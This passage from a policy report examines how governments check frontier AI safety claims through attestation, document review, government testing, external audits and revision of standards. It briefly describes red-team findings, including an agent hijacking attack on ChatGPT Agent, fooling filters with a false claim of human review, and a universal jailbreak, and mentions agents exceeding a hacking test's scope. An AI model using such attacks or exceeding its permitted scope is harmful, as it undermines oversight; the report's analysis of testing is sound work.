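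This check takes a few days of staff time, which is probably why governments accept it so often. It misses anything the developer doesn't want to disclose or doesn't know. For example, on 27 July 2026, the day before the alert about its agents, AISI could have stated in good faith that its hacking tests were under control.

Self-attestation is enough when a false statement would be easy to expose, such as a claim to have published a safety policy. For most other purposes, it needs supporting evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select. This is overstated, since AISI and its US counterpart also test models, though with the companies' consent.

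### Review of documents

Officials or an outside firm can review a developer's policies, approvals, system settings, test logs and incident records, which might take a few people several weeks. Even a fully independent reviewer relies on evidence that the developer wrote and usually selected. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of an evaluation, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. Internal records can often settle the first point and sometimes the second.

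Reviewers should choose the logs themselves. If 5% of a developer's test runs broke the rules, a random sample of 60 logs has about a 95% chance of including at least one of those runs, whereas 60 logs picked by the developer might include none. Random sampling works only if the list of runs is complete, which a reviewer can check by comparing the list with something harder to edit, such as the bill for computing time.

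Even complete records contain only what someone thought to record, so a reviewer may be able to confirm that a team spent 100 hours attacking a safeguard but not how skilled the team was.

### Testing by a government body

Government testers examine the model directly, so they can find faults that the developer doesn't know about. They need scarce specialists, computing power and, for some subjects, security clearances. They don't depend on the developer for income, but they need its cooperation.

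#### The US agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first testing agreements with the US centre in August 2024. MeriTalk reports that the centre later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let the centre evaluate models before release, assess them afterwards and carry out related research. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

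By that date the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, roughly two a month since the first agreements. Some were of models that were still unreleased. NIST didn't say in its announcement how many of the evaluations led a developer to change or delay a release.

The best-documented changes date from 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an attack on ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities and at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them because of the product's other protections. It then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, which takes over an agent by feeding it malicious instructions, and the combination succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within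 one business day.

A team with less time might have stopped at its first conclusion and recorded a pass. CAISI also found the flaws after OpenAI had released the product. Its early access had mainly helped it understand the design, so required testing before release might not have caught them.

AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May to August 2025. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. The teams met about once a week, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses AISI found before AISI tried again. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led OpenAI to fix product settings, change how it enforced its policies, and retrain some of its filters.

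*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how government testers fooled Anthropic's filters by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the content. Anthropic patched that weakness. The testers also found a universal jailbreak (a method that works across many harmful requests) that disguised the exchange so that the filters missed it. In response, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack.

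Although NIST has endorsed both accounts, the developers wrote them and chose which findings to describe. The accounts are good evidence that government testing can improve a product, but they can't show how often a developer fails to act on a finding.

Giving testers deep access also makes it harder to set a pass mark. AISI could read the monitors' reasoning, and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans abusive accounts, advantages that real attackers don't have. By the end of testing, AISI could still find universal attacks, but developing one set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they finished. The same safeguards could therefore fail a test with full access and pass one with an attacker's access, so the people writing a requirement have to specify which access the test uses.

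#### AISI's access

AISI can't compel access, so developers decide whether and when it gets a model, which version it gets and what supporting information comes with it. They can also stop providing access at any time, and the 17-day interruption in autumn 2026 showed that a foreign government can persuade them to do so. The UK's proposed powers over AI-related cyber incidents would fill only part of this gap.

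This weakens AISI's independence even though taxpayers fund it. An institute that needs next year's models has some reason to avoid embarrassing the companies that supply them. There is no public evidence that AISI has softened a result for this reason, and it has published many unwelcome ones, including that it could get past every system's safeguards. But a developer that expected to fail a binding test could decline to take it. A requirement that relies on AISI's testing should therefore treat refusal as a failure to comply, and the government needs a contract or a law to enforce that.

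Testers who are given access also have duties. OpenAI says AISI told it on 3 August, six days after AISI's own alert, that OpenAI models had gone beyond the scope of the July hacking test. A testing agreement should set a deadline for each side to notify the other of such incidents.

#### Control over the results

Government testers also answer to politicians. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The Commerce Department then took details of the May agreements off its website without explanation. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that NIST's director took over as acting head.

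In June, the administration told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while it implemented a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to allow publication where possible, and in August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department to justify the pause and the leadership changes. NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026) reported in November that the centre still had no permanent leader or published reports.

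The pause wasn't total. NIST lists assessments of two Chinese models released after the instruction, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and joint work with AISI. If a centre publishes its findings on foreign models but keeps those on domestic models private, its work on both may be sound, though outsiders can't compare the two.

Limited money and staff also constrain testing. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, told reporters in May that CAISI lacked the technical staff and computing power of the big companies, in a story carried by ABC 17 News. She thought the new agreements might help by providing more resources. If so, CAISI would depend on the companies it tests for those resources.

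### Executive Order 14409

The order that prompted the pause gives the leading role in testing for hacking ability to the NSA, the US signals intelligence and cyber agency. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark for advanced hacking ability, with a threshold.
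2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, determines when a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government, while a model is still under development, whether it is covered.
4. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", under agreed protections for secrecy and intellectual property.
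5. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order sets a benchmark threshold to identify the models the government would like to see, but no score on the benchmark stops a release. Section 3 states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The 30-day period is a maximum and comes before release to partners, so the public release may come later. AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025 ran for more than three months, in roughly weekly rounds. At that pace, 30 days would allow about four rounds.

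The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, or officials might define covered models too narrowly. The government would also create an attractive target for spies by collecting sensitive details about many models. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not be covered.

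#### The programme so far

The White House met its August deadline but didn't publish the framework, which sets out how the government and developers will deal with each other. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark but doesn't provide for classifying the framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only selected companies would know the details. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies at the White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the arrangement, while smaller laboratories objected to the secrecy.

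The White House also told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). A check before release matters most for these models. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, wouldn't name the companies taking part, and it was unclear whether any had yet supplied a model through the programme.

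Developers can decline to join the program but can't refuse the designation, as Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, points out (Breaking Defense, 2026). The designation has no stated penalty, but developers may still worry about it because the administration has other powers. In June it made Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the journalist Amrith Ramkumar told PBS was the first known case of its kind. The administration has since lifted the restrictions. After seeing this, other developers might hesitate to volunteer evidence that their own models are dangerous.

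#### One official as author and judge

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside has the access and expertise to catch a mistake. Other agencies help build the benchmark, but they can only advise on the final determination.

The NSA is also a prospective user of these models. Kosiba said it wanted access to all of them, and it already uses versions of Mythos experimentally, in part to look for weaknesses in foreign networks. A developer that submits a model for a safety check is therefore giving it to an agency with its own reasons to want a capable hacking tool. The order calls for limits on how the government may use the models, but the framework that contains them has not been published.

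The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as independent assessors. These are non-profit laboratories that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they take no money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners so that an electricity company, for example, could see how to qualify.

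An extra assessor takes time and money, but the federation considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts. The extra assessor would probably catch technical errors, such as a badly configured model or a faulty scorer. It seems less useful against political pressure, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, and a laboratory that depends on that department for income may be slow to contradict it.

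#### The security case for secrecy

The government has good reasons to classify the benchmark. A realistic test of hacking ability may use vulnerabilities that nobody has fixed, or copy the layout of networks that the government defends. If the tasks became public, attackers could study them and developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident. A developer who knew the exact threshold could also aim just below it. Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, argues for publishing CAISI's research but accepts that the NSA's expertise is critical and that foreign states may try to steal the technology or corrupt models. IAPS welcomed the classified benchmarks as a step towards managing security risks more systematically.

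This argument supports withholding the test questions and perhaps the exact threshold. It gives much less support to withholding the procedure for challenging a designation, the criteria for trusted partners, or the number of models tested. Jake Taylor, who set up CAISI, argues that the capacity to check AI systems is growing more slowly than the systems' abilities. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), he calls for benchmarks that are public and interpretable. Fully public hacking tests would soon lose their value, but the government could publish a practice set and its scoring method while keeping the real tasks secret.

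The programme has already lost some trust because of its secrecy. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reports that critics led by the group Protect Democracy have sued over the undisclosed framework, alleging that it could conceal corruption. They have offered no public proof of this, but officials who choose in private which companies get early access to powerful models will find the suspicion hard to dispel.

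### External audit with access to non-public information

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party checking of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to private information. Auditors might examine a model's internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power and the minutes of safety decisions, and interview staff. They would look at the whole company, including its internal use of models it never releases. A government tester who receives only the model can't see any of this.

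The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much an auditor has to take on trust:

- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly reaches conclusions about one system.
- **AAL-2** requires more private information and less reliance on the company's statements, and covers risks across the company.
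- **AAL-3** leaves fewer of the company's assumptions unchecked, but isn't yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out any deception serious enough to affect the conclusions. It isn't feasible yet either.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Nobody can yet do better than AAL-2, so even a very good audit today cannot rule out that a determined company has deceived its auditor. An audit's conclusion can also become misleading within days of a model update. Under the proposal, auditors therefore state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding lapses when those conditions change.

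#### Too few auditors

Complaints about the shortage of auditors are not new. In its 2024 work on AI accountability, NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, described a supply of qualified people as essential to good evaluation. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* still describes the field as growing but young. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* aims to remove barriers to the market's growth.

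A rough calculation suggests that qualified auditors are scarcer than money. AVERI, the institute that Brundage founded to promote these audits, sought $13 million to employ 14 people for two years, according to AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*. That is about $460,000 per person per year, including overheads. If an AAL-2 audit took ten people three months (an illustrative figure), it would cost roughly $1.2 million, which a leading developer could easily afford. But if five developers each needed four audits a year, the audits would require 50 person-years of expert work annually, equivalent to about half of AISI's technical staff. Many of the people who could do this work are already employed by AISI, its counterparts or the developers.

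Governments could reduce the load on AI evaluation specialists by having ordinary security firms check who has access to model weights and whether logs are complete, which these firms can already do. The specialists could then concentrate on the model and the safety argument.

#### Auditors who need their clients

An auditor that a developer selects and pays has a reason to please it. Commenters warned NTIA that the companies hiring auditors could capture them, and Tech Policy Press draws the same lesson from the collapse of the energy company Enron. Developers also strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information, so even an unpaid auditor may worry about not being invited back.

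Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want a body that oversees auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees company accountants. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that could sell or carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. These contributors know the practical difficulties well, but a government should get advice from elsewhere on how many audits to require.

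Tech Policy Press published a plan for developers to pay into a common assessment fund. Pooling the money would keep a company's fee from influencing its auditor's verdict, provided that someone other than the companies assigns the auditors. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that an independent clearinghouse handle accreditation and funding. Either plan would do more for independence than disclosure rules, under which companies disclose conflicts of interest but don't have to remove them. Neither plan would guarantee access, because an auditor, like AISI, needs a contract or a law to get it.

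### Matching the check to the requirement

External audits and government tests have different strengths. Auditors can see how a company behaves, while government testers may know things about weapons or foreign attackers that no private auditor is allowed to know. The table lists the least demanding check that would be enough for each kind of requirement, based on present evidence. Document review is enough only if the reviewer can choose which records to see.

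| Requirement | Weakest sufficient check | Why less would not do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a safety policy | Self-attestation | Anyone can look for the policy, so a false claim is easy to expose |
| Follow the published policy | Document review | The policy alone says nothing about conduct |
| Report incidents | Document review, with sampled logs | A developer that reports nothing may be safe, unaware or silent |
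| Limit and log agents' network access | Document review, plus a connection test that the assessor watches | Correct settings on paper may be switched off in practice |
| Protect weights from criminals | External audit, including an attempted theft | Records can't show that the defences hold |
| Protect weights from foreign intelligence services | Government testing | Private auditors rarely know these attackers' methods |
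| Stay below a limit on hacking or weapons-related ability | Government testing, with safeguards off | The developer gains from weak elicitation, and some test material is secret |
| Have a qualified team attack the safeguards for a set time | Document review, with full logs and the testers' qualifications | A bare statement can't show who attacked or for how long |
| Reach a stated level of safeguard strength | Government testing or external audit, with access to the safeguards | The result depends heavily on the attackers' skill |
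| Measure and report monitorability | External audit | The checker needs internal models and their written reasoning |
| Control the internal use of new models | External audit | No outsider can test a model that the developer hasn't disclosed |
| Maintain a safety case for a training run | External audit at AAL-2 | The checker has to compare the argument with training records and staff accounts |

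## Consulting on, publishing and revising requirements

Even after deciding the wording, the pass mark and how compliance will be checked, a drafter knows less than developers about how a requirement will work inside their companies. Publishing a draft is an easy way to find mistakes before anyone has to comply. But it also gives developers a chance to weaken the text, and it takes months, during which the models improve.

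### The drafting stages

A full process has six stages. Revision 3 of NIST's SP 800-171, which sets security requirements for companies that hold sensitive federal information, went through the first five. It isn't about AI, but NIST finished it, so its dates show how long the process can take.

| Stage | What it adds | SP 800-171, Revision 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Call for evidence | Facts and options, before officials have a text to defend | July 2022 |
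| Public draft | Wording that people can try out on their own systems | May 2023, with a second draft in November |
| Comments | Errors, costs, loopholes and forgotten cases | About two months for each draft |
| Response to comments | Reasons for accepting or rejecting each point | An analysis of the first call in November 2022, then explanations with each draft |
| Final version | A fixed text to comply with | May 2024 |
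| Review date | A commitment to look at the text again | None |

In July 2022, NIST asked for comments on how people used the existing requirements and whether they were adequate, according to its *Summary and Analysis of Responses to CUI Series Pre-Draft Call for Comments*. *NIST outlines proposed updates to foundational publication for handling controlled unclassified information* (Friedman, 2023) reports that NIST published four pages of analysis in November and previewed its changes the following February. NIST had not yet released a draft by then, seven months after the call, and the final version came 22 months after the call.

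Officials in a hurry are most tempted to skip responding to comments, because they can publish the requirements without doing so. But outsiders then can't tell whether officials rejected an objection for a good reason or never read it.

### NIST's public drafts

AI 800-1, NIST's guidance on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models, began with a request for information on 21 December 2023, which covered several tasks that President Biden's AI order had given the agency. In *Response to the RFI related to NIST's assignments*, Schuett, Koessler and Anderljung (2024) suggested that developers combine fixed rules with estimates of risk. For example, a developer might commit to releasing a model only if it raised the chance of a biological attack on US soil by no more than 0.1%. They acknowledged that methods for estimating such risks were still in development. A call for evidence is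 the right time to raise such an idea, because officials can consider it and drop it without rewriting anything.

The US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) released the first draft of its guidelines on managing misuse risk from dual-use foundation models in July 2024. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented, and the institute released a second draft on 15 January 2025. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the main changes, including new appendices on evaluation methods, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse. The institute also adapted the guidance for developers of open models and put more weight on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do without it.

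Comments on scope had less effect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, pointed out in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) that accidents and misaligned models would need their own guidance. ("US AISI" is the American institute.) The second draft was still about misuse. Guidance on agents that exceed their instructions came in October 2026, after agents had attacked real organisations. Drafters can fairly set aside comments as out of scope, but somebody should keep a list of them and decide who will deal with them.

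The second comment period closed on 15 March 2025, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version since. President Trump revoked Biden's order five days after the second draft came out, and the institute was given a new name and mandate in June 2025. A note added in March 2026 to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) describes the project as still active as of August 2025, but this is weak evidence that anyone is working on it now.

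AI 800-1 took 450 days from the request for information to the end of the second comment period. Public comment was open for only 147 of those days. Officials spent the other two-thirds of the time reading, writing and getting approval, so shortening the comment periods would have saved little time.

NIST has followed the same process for its later AI guidance. On 30 January 2026, it released a draft of AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark tests, and allowed 60 days for comment. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked readers which of the practices were already established and which were still emerging. Anyone who later wants to turn the guidance into requirements needs this information, because established practices are much more likely to be feasible.

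NIST has allowed 90 days for comments on SP 2400-801, the draft on uplift studies, until 22 February 2027. If the agency then takes as long as it did after the first round of comments on AI 800-1, it will publish a second draft around the end of June.

### The fast joint release

The key practices on AI agent incidents came out much faster. The three agencies published version 1.0 on 16 October 2026, 80 days after AISI's monitoring raised the alert about its own agents.

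The agencies seem to have issued the practices without a public draft. The nearest thing to a public consultation was NIST's workshop on 14 May, which covered incident management in general and took place before most of the summer's escapes. How far the workshop shaped the practices is unclear, since NIST published its workshop report on 2 November, more than two weeks after the practices came out. The agencies may also have consulted developers privately.

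Four days after the release, NSA (2026) issued an announcement that didn't quite match the text it had co-written with NIST and CISA. The announcement described control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent." The text's definition depends on the operator's policies, not the user's intent, and includes actions that affect nobody outside the organisation. The NSA also urged all organisations using AI to adopt the practices, although the text was written mainly for those that train or evaluate highly capable agents.

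These differences do little harm in voluntary advice. If a binding duty to report incidents used the NSA's wording, a company could cite it to justify not reporting an agent that broke through internal controls and was stopped there. Several hundred outside readers would probably have noticed the problem in a draft.

Publishing quickly was still the right choice in October, because companies were running risky tests every week and reasonable advice then was more useful to them than polished advice the following autumn. For a binding requirement, a government can get most of that speed by issuing an interim text, opening it to comments the same day, and setting a date on which it lapses unless officials have answered the comments.

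### The standards-body route

The UK's code of practice on AI cyber security went from a government department to a standards body. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a draft in May 2024, took comments until August, and published its response and the final code on 31 January 2025. The final code added a 13th principle to the draft's 12, covering the safe disposal of data and models.

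The department then took the code to ETSI, a European standards organisation whose members include many companies. ETSI published TS 104 223, a technical specification based on the code, in April 2025. By January 2026 it had also published a European standard, EN 304 223. A technical committee can approve a specification by itself, so the specification took only about three months. A European standard also needs a public enquiry and a vote by national standards organisations, which must then adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

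Britain's AI code became a European standard 20 months after the British draft, although developers had the final British text in less than nine months. Britain had taken the same route with its 2018 code on connected household devices, which became a European standard in June 2020. That step took 20 months from the final British code, compared with about 12 months for the AI code.

By spending that time, the government got a text that companies can use in many countries and that other governments can adopt without appearing to copy British policy, but it gave up control of the wording. If the department now wanted to add a lesson from the summer's incidents, it could change its own code in weeks, but to change the standard it would have to persuade a committee and then a majority of national bodies. Until they agreed, companies would face two different versions.

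### Who takes part

Developers know things that officials can't easily find out, such as what a control costs, how often it blocks legitimate work and which tests their staff have stopped trusting. Requirements written without consulting them would be worse. But developers also save money if the requirements are weak, and a large developer may gain from requirements so elaborate that smaller rivals can't afford to comply. These incentives create a risk of capture, where the drafters come to serve the interests of the companies they are supposed to constrain.

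The comments on AI 800-1 suggest that commenters influenced the second draft. The AI Alliance, a coalition that IBM and Meta launched to promote open AI development, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations in that draft. In *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted stronger safety rules, also welcomed changes in line with its earlier advice. Both groups had a reason to tell their supporters that they had been effective.

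Research on other federal rules is more worrying. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined more than 30 US rules and almost 1,700 comments on them. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction that business commenters wanted, and did not appear to do so for other groups. This may be partly because business comments contained better evidence, but it still suggests that an open comment period can favour those with the resources to use it well.

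Taking part demands a lot of staff time from a small organisation. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit in Oxford, had already sent NIST two submissions in 2024 when its researchers commented on the first draft of AI 800-1 (Schuett, Williams and colleagues, in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*). A big developer can assign permanent staff to this work. Standards committees meet for years, which also makes taking part harder for small organisations. Partly because of concern about the influence of large foreign companies, the EU changed its rules in 2022 so that only national standards bodies may take the main decisions on standards the European Commission requests from ETSI and its sister organisations.

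Developers can also shape a text before the public sees it. The draft of AI 800-2 drew on CAISI's work with leading US developers, and NIST reports that industry representatives joined the international network's members to discuss the same subject in San Diego in December 2025, the month before the draft came out. These conversations probably improved the draft, but the public comments record only the changes people requested after it was published, so they don't show whether developers had earlier persuaded officials to leave something out.

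Government agencies have interests too. In 2006 NIST published a standard for generating random numbers that included a method from the NSA. The following year, two cryptographers publicly showed that whoever had chosen the method's constants could have kept a secret key for predicting its output. NIST didn't advise against using the method until six years later, in 2013, after newspapers reported on leaked NSA documents, and removed it later. The NSA helped write the October practices and is also a prospective user of the models they cover.

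#### Limiting capture

The simplest protection is to publish the comments. For SP 800-172, a set of stricter security requirements for sensitive federal information, NIST posts every comment on the latest draft unaltered, with the sender's name. The 15 senders include Google, the US Navy and two defence industry associations, and five of the comments arrived on the last day. By contrast, CAISI said it did not plan to publish the feedback on AI 800-2. Developers may write more frankly about security weaknesses in private, but officials could remove those details from the published copies.

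Officials can also ask developers for measurements and have people with nothing to gain from a requirement write it. If a developer says a test would take three months, it should show how long its last comparable test took. The response to comments should list each substantial change, who asked for it and what evidence they gave. Paying a few independent experts to take part in the consultation would cost very little compared with a frontier evaluation.

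Some industry requests are partly right. SIIA, a software trade association, asked NIST to label practices in AI 800-1 as "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed. This label is better than a requirement that nobody can meet. But if it has no end date, developers can ignore the practice indefinitely and have no reason to help develop a way to measure it. A drafter could accept the label for two years and have the safety body report on progress before the label expires.

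It also helps to have someone look for loopholes in the draft, as a tester would look for flaws in a model. A lawyer and an engineer could spend a week looking for the easiest way to comply without removing the danger. Had they done this with the October practices, they might have noticed that an allowlist that looks strict can still include GitHub.

### How requirements age

AI tests can become outdated before officials finish writing about them. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments, in March 2026, humans could solve all of its environments and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

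Suppose a government had decided at the launch of ARC-AGI-3, which isn't a safety test, to impose extra duties on any model that scored above 80%. If it drafted the requirement at the pace of AI 800-1, the second draft would appear in April 2027, five months after a model had reached the maximum score. GPT-6.2 Astra scored above the threshold on one setup and below it on the other, so the draft would also be ambiguous if it didn't specify the setup.

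A test becomes less useful once models have been trained on its questions, and keeping the questions secret slows this. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a voluntary NIST programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. But a secret test can still become outdated if models get good enough to solve every question.

When a safety body replaces an outdated test, it can't simply keep the old score limit, because 20% on a harder test may represent much more dangerous ability than 20% on the old one. It should run both tests on several existing models. If officials set the original limit just below the score of a model that worried them, they can set the new limit just below that model's score on the new test.

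Controls become less effective as attackers and models find ways around them. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, building on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that it said supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. The proof is another reason to have operators keep retesting their controls.

How often an agency revises a text depends heavily on the subject. NIST (2026) released the first revision of its 2006 information security handbook in October. Its list of attacks on machine learning now comes out in editions with the date in the title, so readers can tell how old the text is. NIST (2026) opened the draft of the 2026 edition to comments on 9 November, with a focus on attacks against AI agents.

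#### Drafting time and revision time

Some arithmetic shows where speed matters most. Suppose officials gather their evidence at the start, spend *D* months drafting, and leave the text in force for *I* months. The evidence is *D* months old on the first day and *D* + *I* months old on the last, so its average age while the requirement is in force is

*D* + *I*/2.

If drafting takes 15 months, about as long as AI 800-1 took to reach the end of its second comment period, and a new version comes out every two years, the requirements in force lag the research by an average of 27 months. A government could reduce that to 21 months either by revising every year or by keeping the two-year cycle and cutting drafting to nine months. Shorter drafting is much better for developers, who would have half as many changes to deal with as under yearly revision. It is probably feasible, since officials had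 the text for most of the time AI 800-1 took.

### When to revise

A fixed review date is easy to plan for, and officials can't skip it unnoticed. But the review may not come when it is needed. If reviews took place every January, the July incidents would have fallen six months after one review and six months before the next.

The result of a capability test can start a review before any harm occurs. This works only if the test can still distinguish between models and someone runs it and reports the score. A developer who expects a high score to bring new duties has a reason to delay the test or run it with little effort, so the safety body should run the test itself where it can.

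Incidents are the most persuasive evidence for revising a requirement, but by then somebody has usually been harmed or narrowly escaped harm. They also draw attention to the most recent failure. If an operator broke the rule, the problem may be poor enforcement rather than the rule's wording. An incident is a stronger reason to revise if the operator complied with the requirement or wasn't covered by it.

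A sensible requirement would use all of these triggers. The following text and its figures are illustrative:

> The safety body shall review this requirement every 24 months. It shall also start a review within 14 days if a model scores above 80% on the hardest reference tests, using any setup that the body can reproduce, or if an incident of the kind this requirement is meant to prevent occurs at an operator that complied with it or was outside its scope. The body shall publish its decision and reasons within 60 days. Any change shall take effect six months after publication. If that delay would expose people to serious harm, the body may bring a change into effect after 14 days, but the change shall lapse after nine months unless the body has consulted on it.

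The clause counts results from any reproducible setup because people who misuse a model can adapt their tools too. A trigger tied to the standard setup would have missed a result like the one on ARC-AGI-3 in November. The expiry date lets the safety body act as quickly as the US agencies did in October without making a hastily written text permanent.

#### Stability for those who must comply

Every revision costs money, even when it improves the text, because developers have to retrain staff, rebuild tests and renegotiate with suppliers. Assessors also can't compare results from before and after the change. If changes come too often, companies may wait for the next version before spending anything.

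The US Defense Department faced this problem with SP 800-171. Its contracts tied suppliers to whichever version was current when it asked for bids, so Revision 3 would have immediately changed new contractors' duties. In May 2024, less than two weeks before NIST published Revision 3, the department told contractors to keep following Revision 2. This gave suppliers time to prepare, but it also meant the newer requirements had no immediate effect on the companies they were mainly written for.

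A drafter can reduce the conflict by putting the parts that go out of date quickly in an annex. The duty to test a model before release can stay the same for years in the main text, while the annex lists the current tests, settings and pass marks. Developers can build a permanent testing team around the duty and expect the annex to change. Because the annex determines how strict the requirement is, changes to it need published reasons and at least a short comment period. Otherwise a company that failed to get its way in the main text could do so through the annex, which fewer people watch.

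Models already in training need a transitional rule. A developer might reasonably ask to follow the version of the requirements in force when its training run began, since a new test halfway through could upset months of planning. That is fair for paperwork and report formats. But if an incident has just shown a control to be inadequate, following the old version would leave the same gap in the newest and most capable models, so the developer should have to switch before the next run.

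## Voluntary guidance and agreements

Most of the government texts described so far, including the October practices on agent incidents, are voluntary. Developers can ignore them without breaking the law, but may still comply if they could otherwise lose staff, customers, insurance cover or influence, or be sued.

### What can hold a developer to a promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public assessment, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. But a developer's reputation suffers only if outsiders find out what it did, for example that it skipped a test.

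Large customers have more power over developers than individual users do. A bank can make a developer's safety promise binding by writing it into their contract. Most individual users can't tell whether a developer has kept its promise, and some would prefer a model that refuses less.

Insurers can ask about precautions and make cover depend on the answers. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a manufacturer's cyber policy because the company had wrongly stated that it used multi-factor authentication. An insurer could similarly make cover depend on a network allowlist for AI agents. This should work for ordinary losses, such as an agent deleting a client's files. It is less promising for catastrophes, because insurers have no record of past losses to base prices on and no reason to care about damage above the policy's limit.

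Developers also want good relations with government so that they can see drafts early and win contracts. Since the US administration made Anthropic shut off two models in June, they have also had reason to fear displeasing it. Officials can use this influence for purposes other than safety, as the White House did when it asked developers to keep new models from AISI.

A mild voluntary commitment can appeal to companies if the alternative is a strict law later. The appeal lasts only as long as they think the law might pass.

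Liability for false statements is the closest thing to legal enforcement of voluntary commitments. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statements deceive its customers, even if no law required the company to make them. The FTC accused Facebook of breaking its own privacy promises and settled the case in 2012. In 2019, it obtained a $5 billion penalty from Facebook for violating the settlement. Investors can also sue over misleading statements.

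However, courts usually treat a claim such as "we take safety seriously" as too vague to be false, so a company's lawyers have good reason to make its promises vaguer. A safety body that wants promises with some legal weight should ask for statements of fact that can be proved false, such as "an outside team spent 100 hours attacking this model in October", rather than statements that probably can't be, such as "we maintain robust safeguards".

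### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

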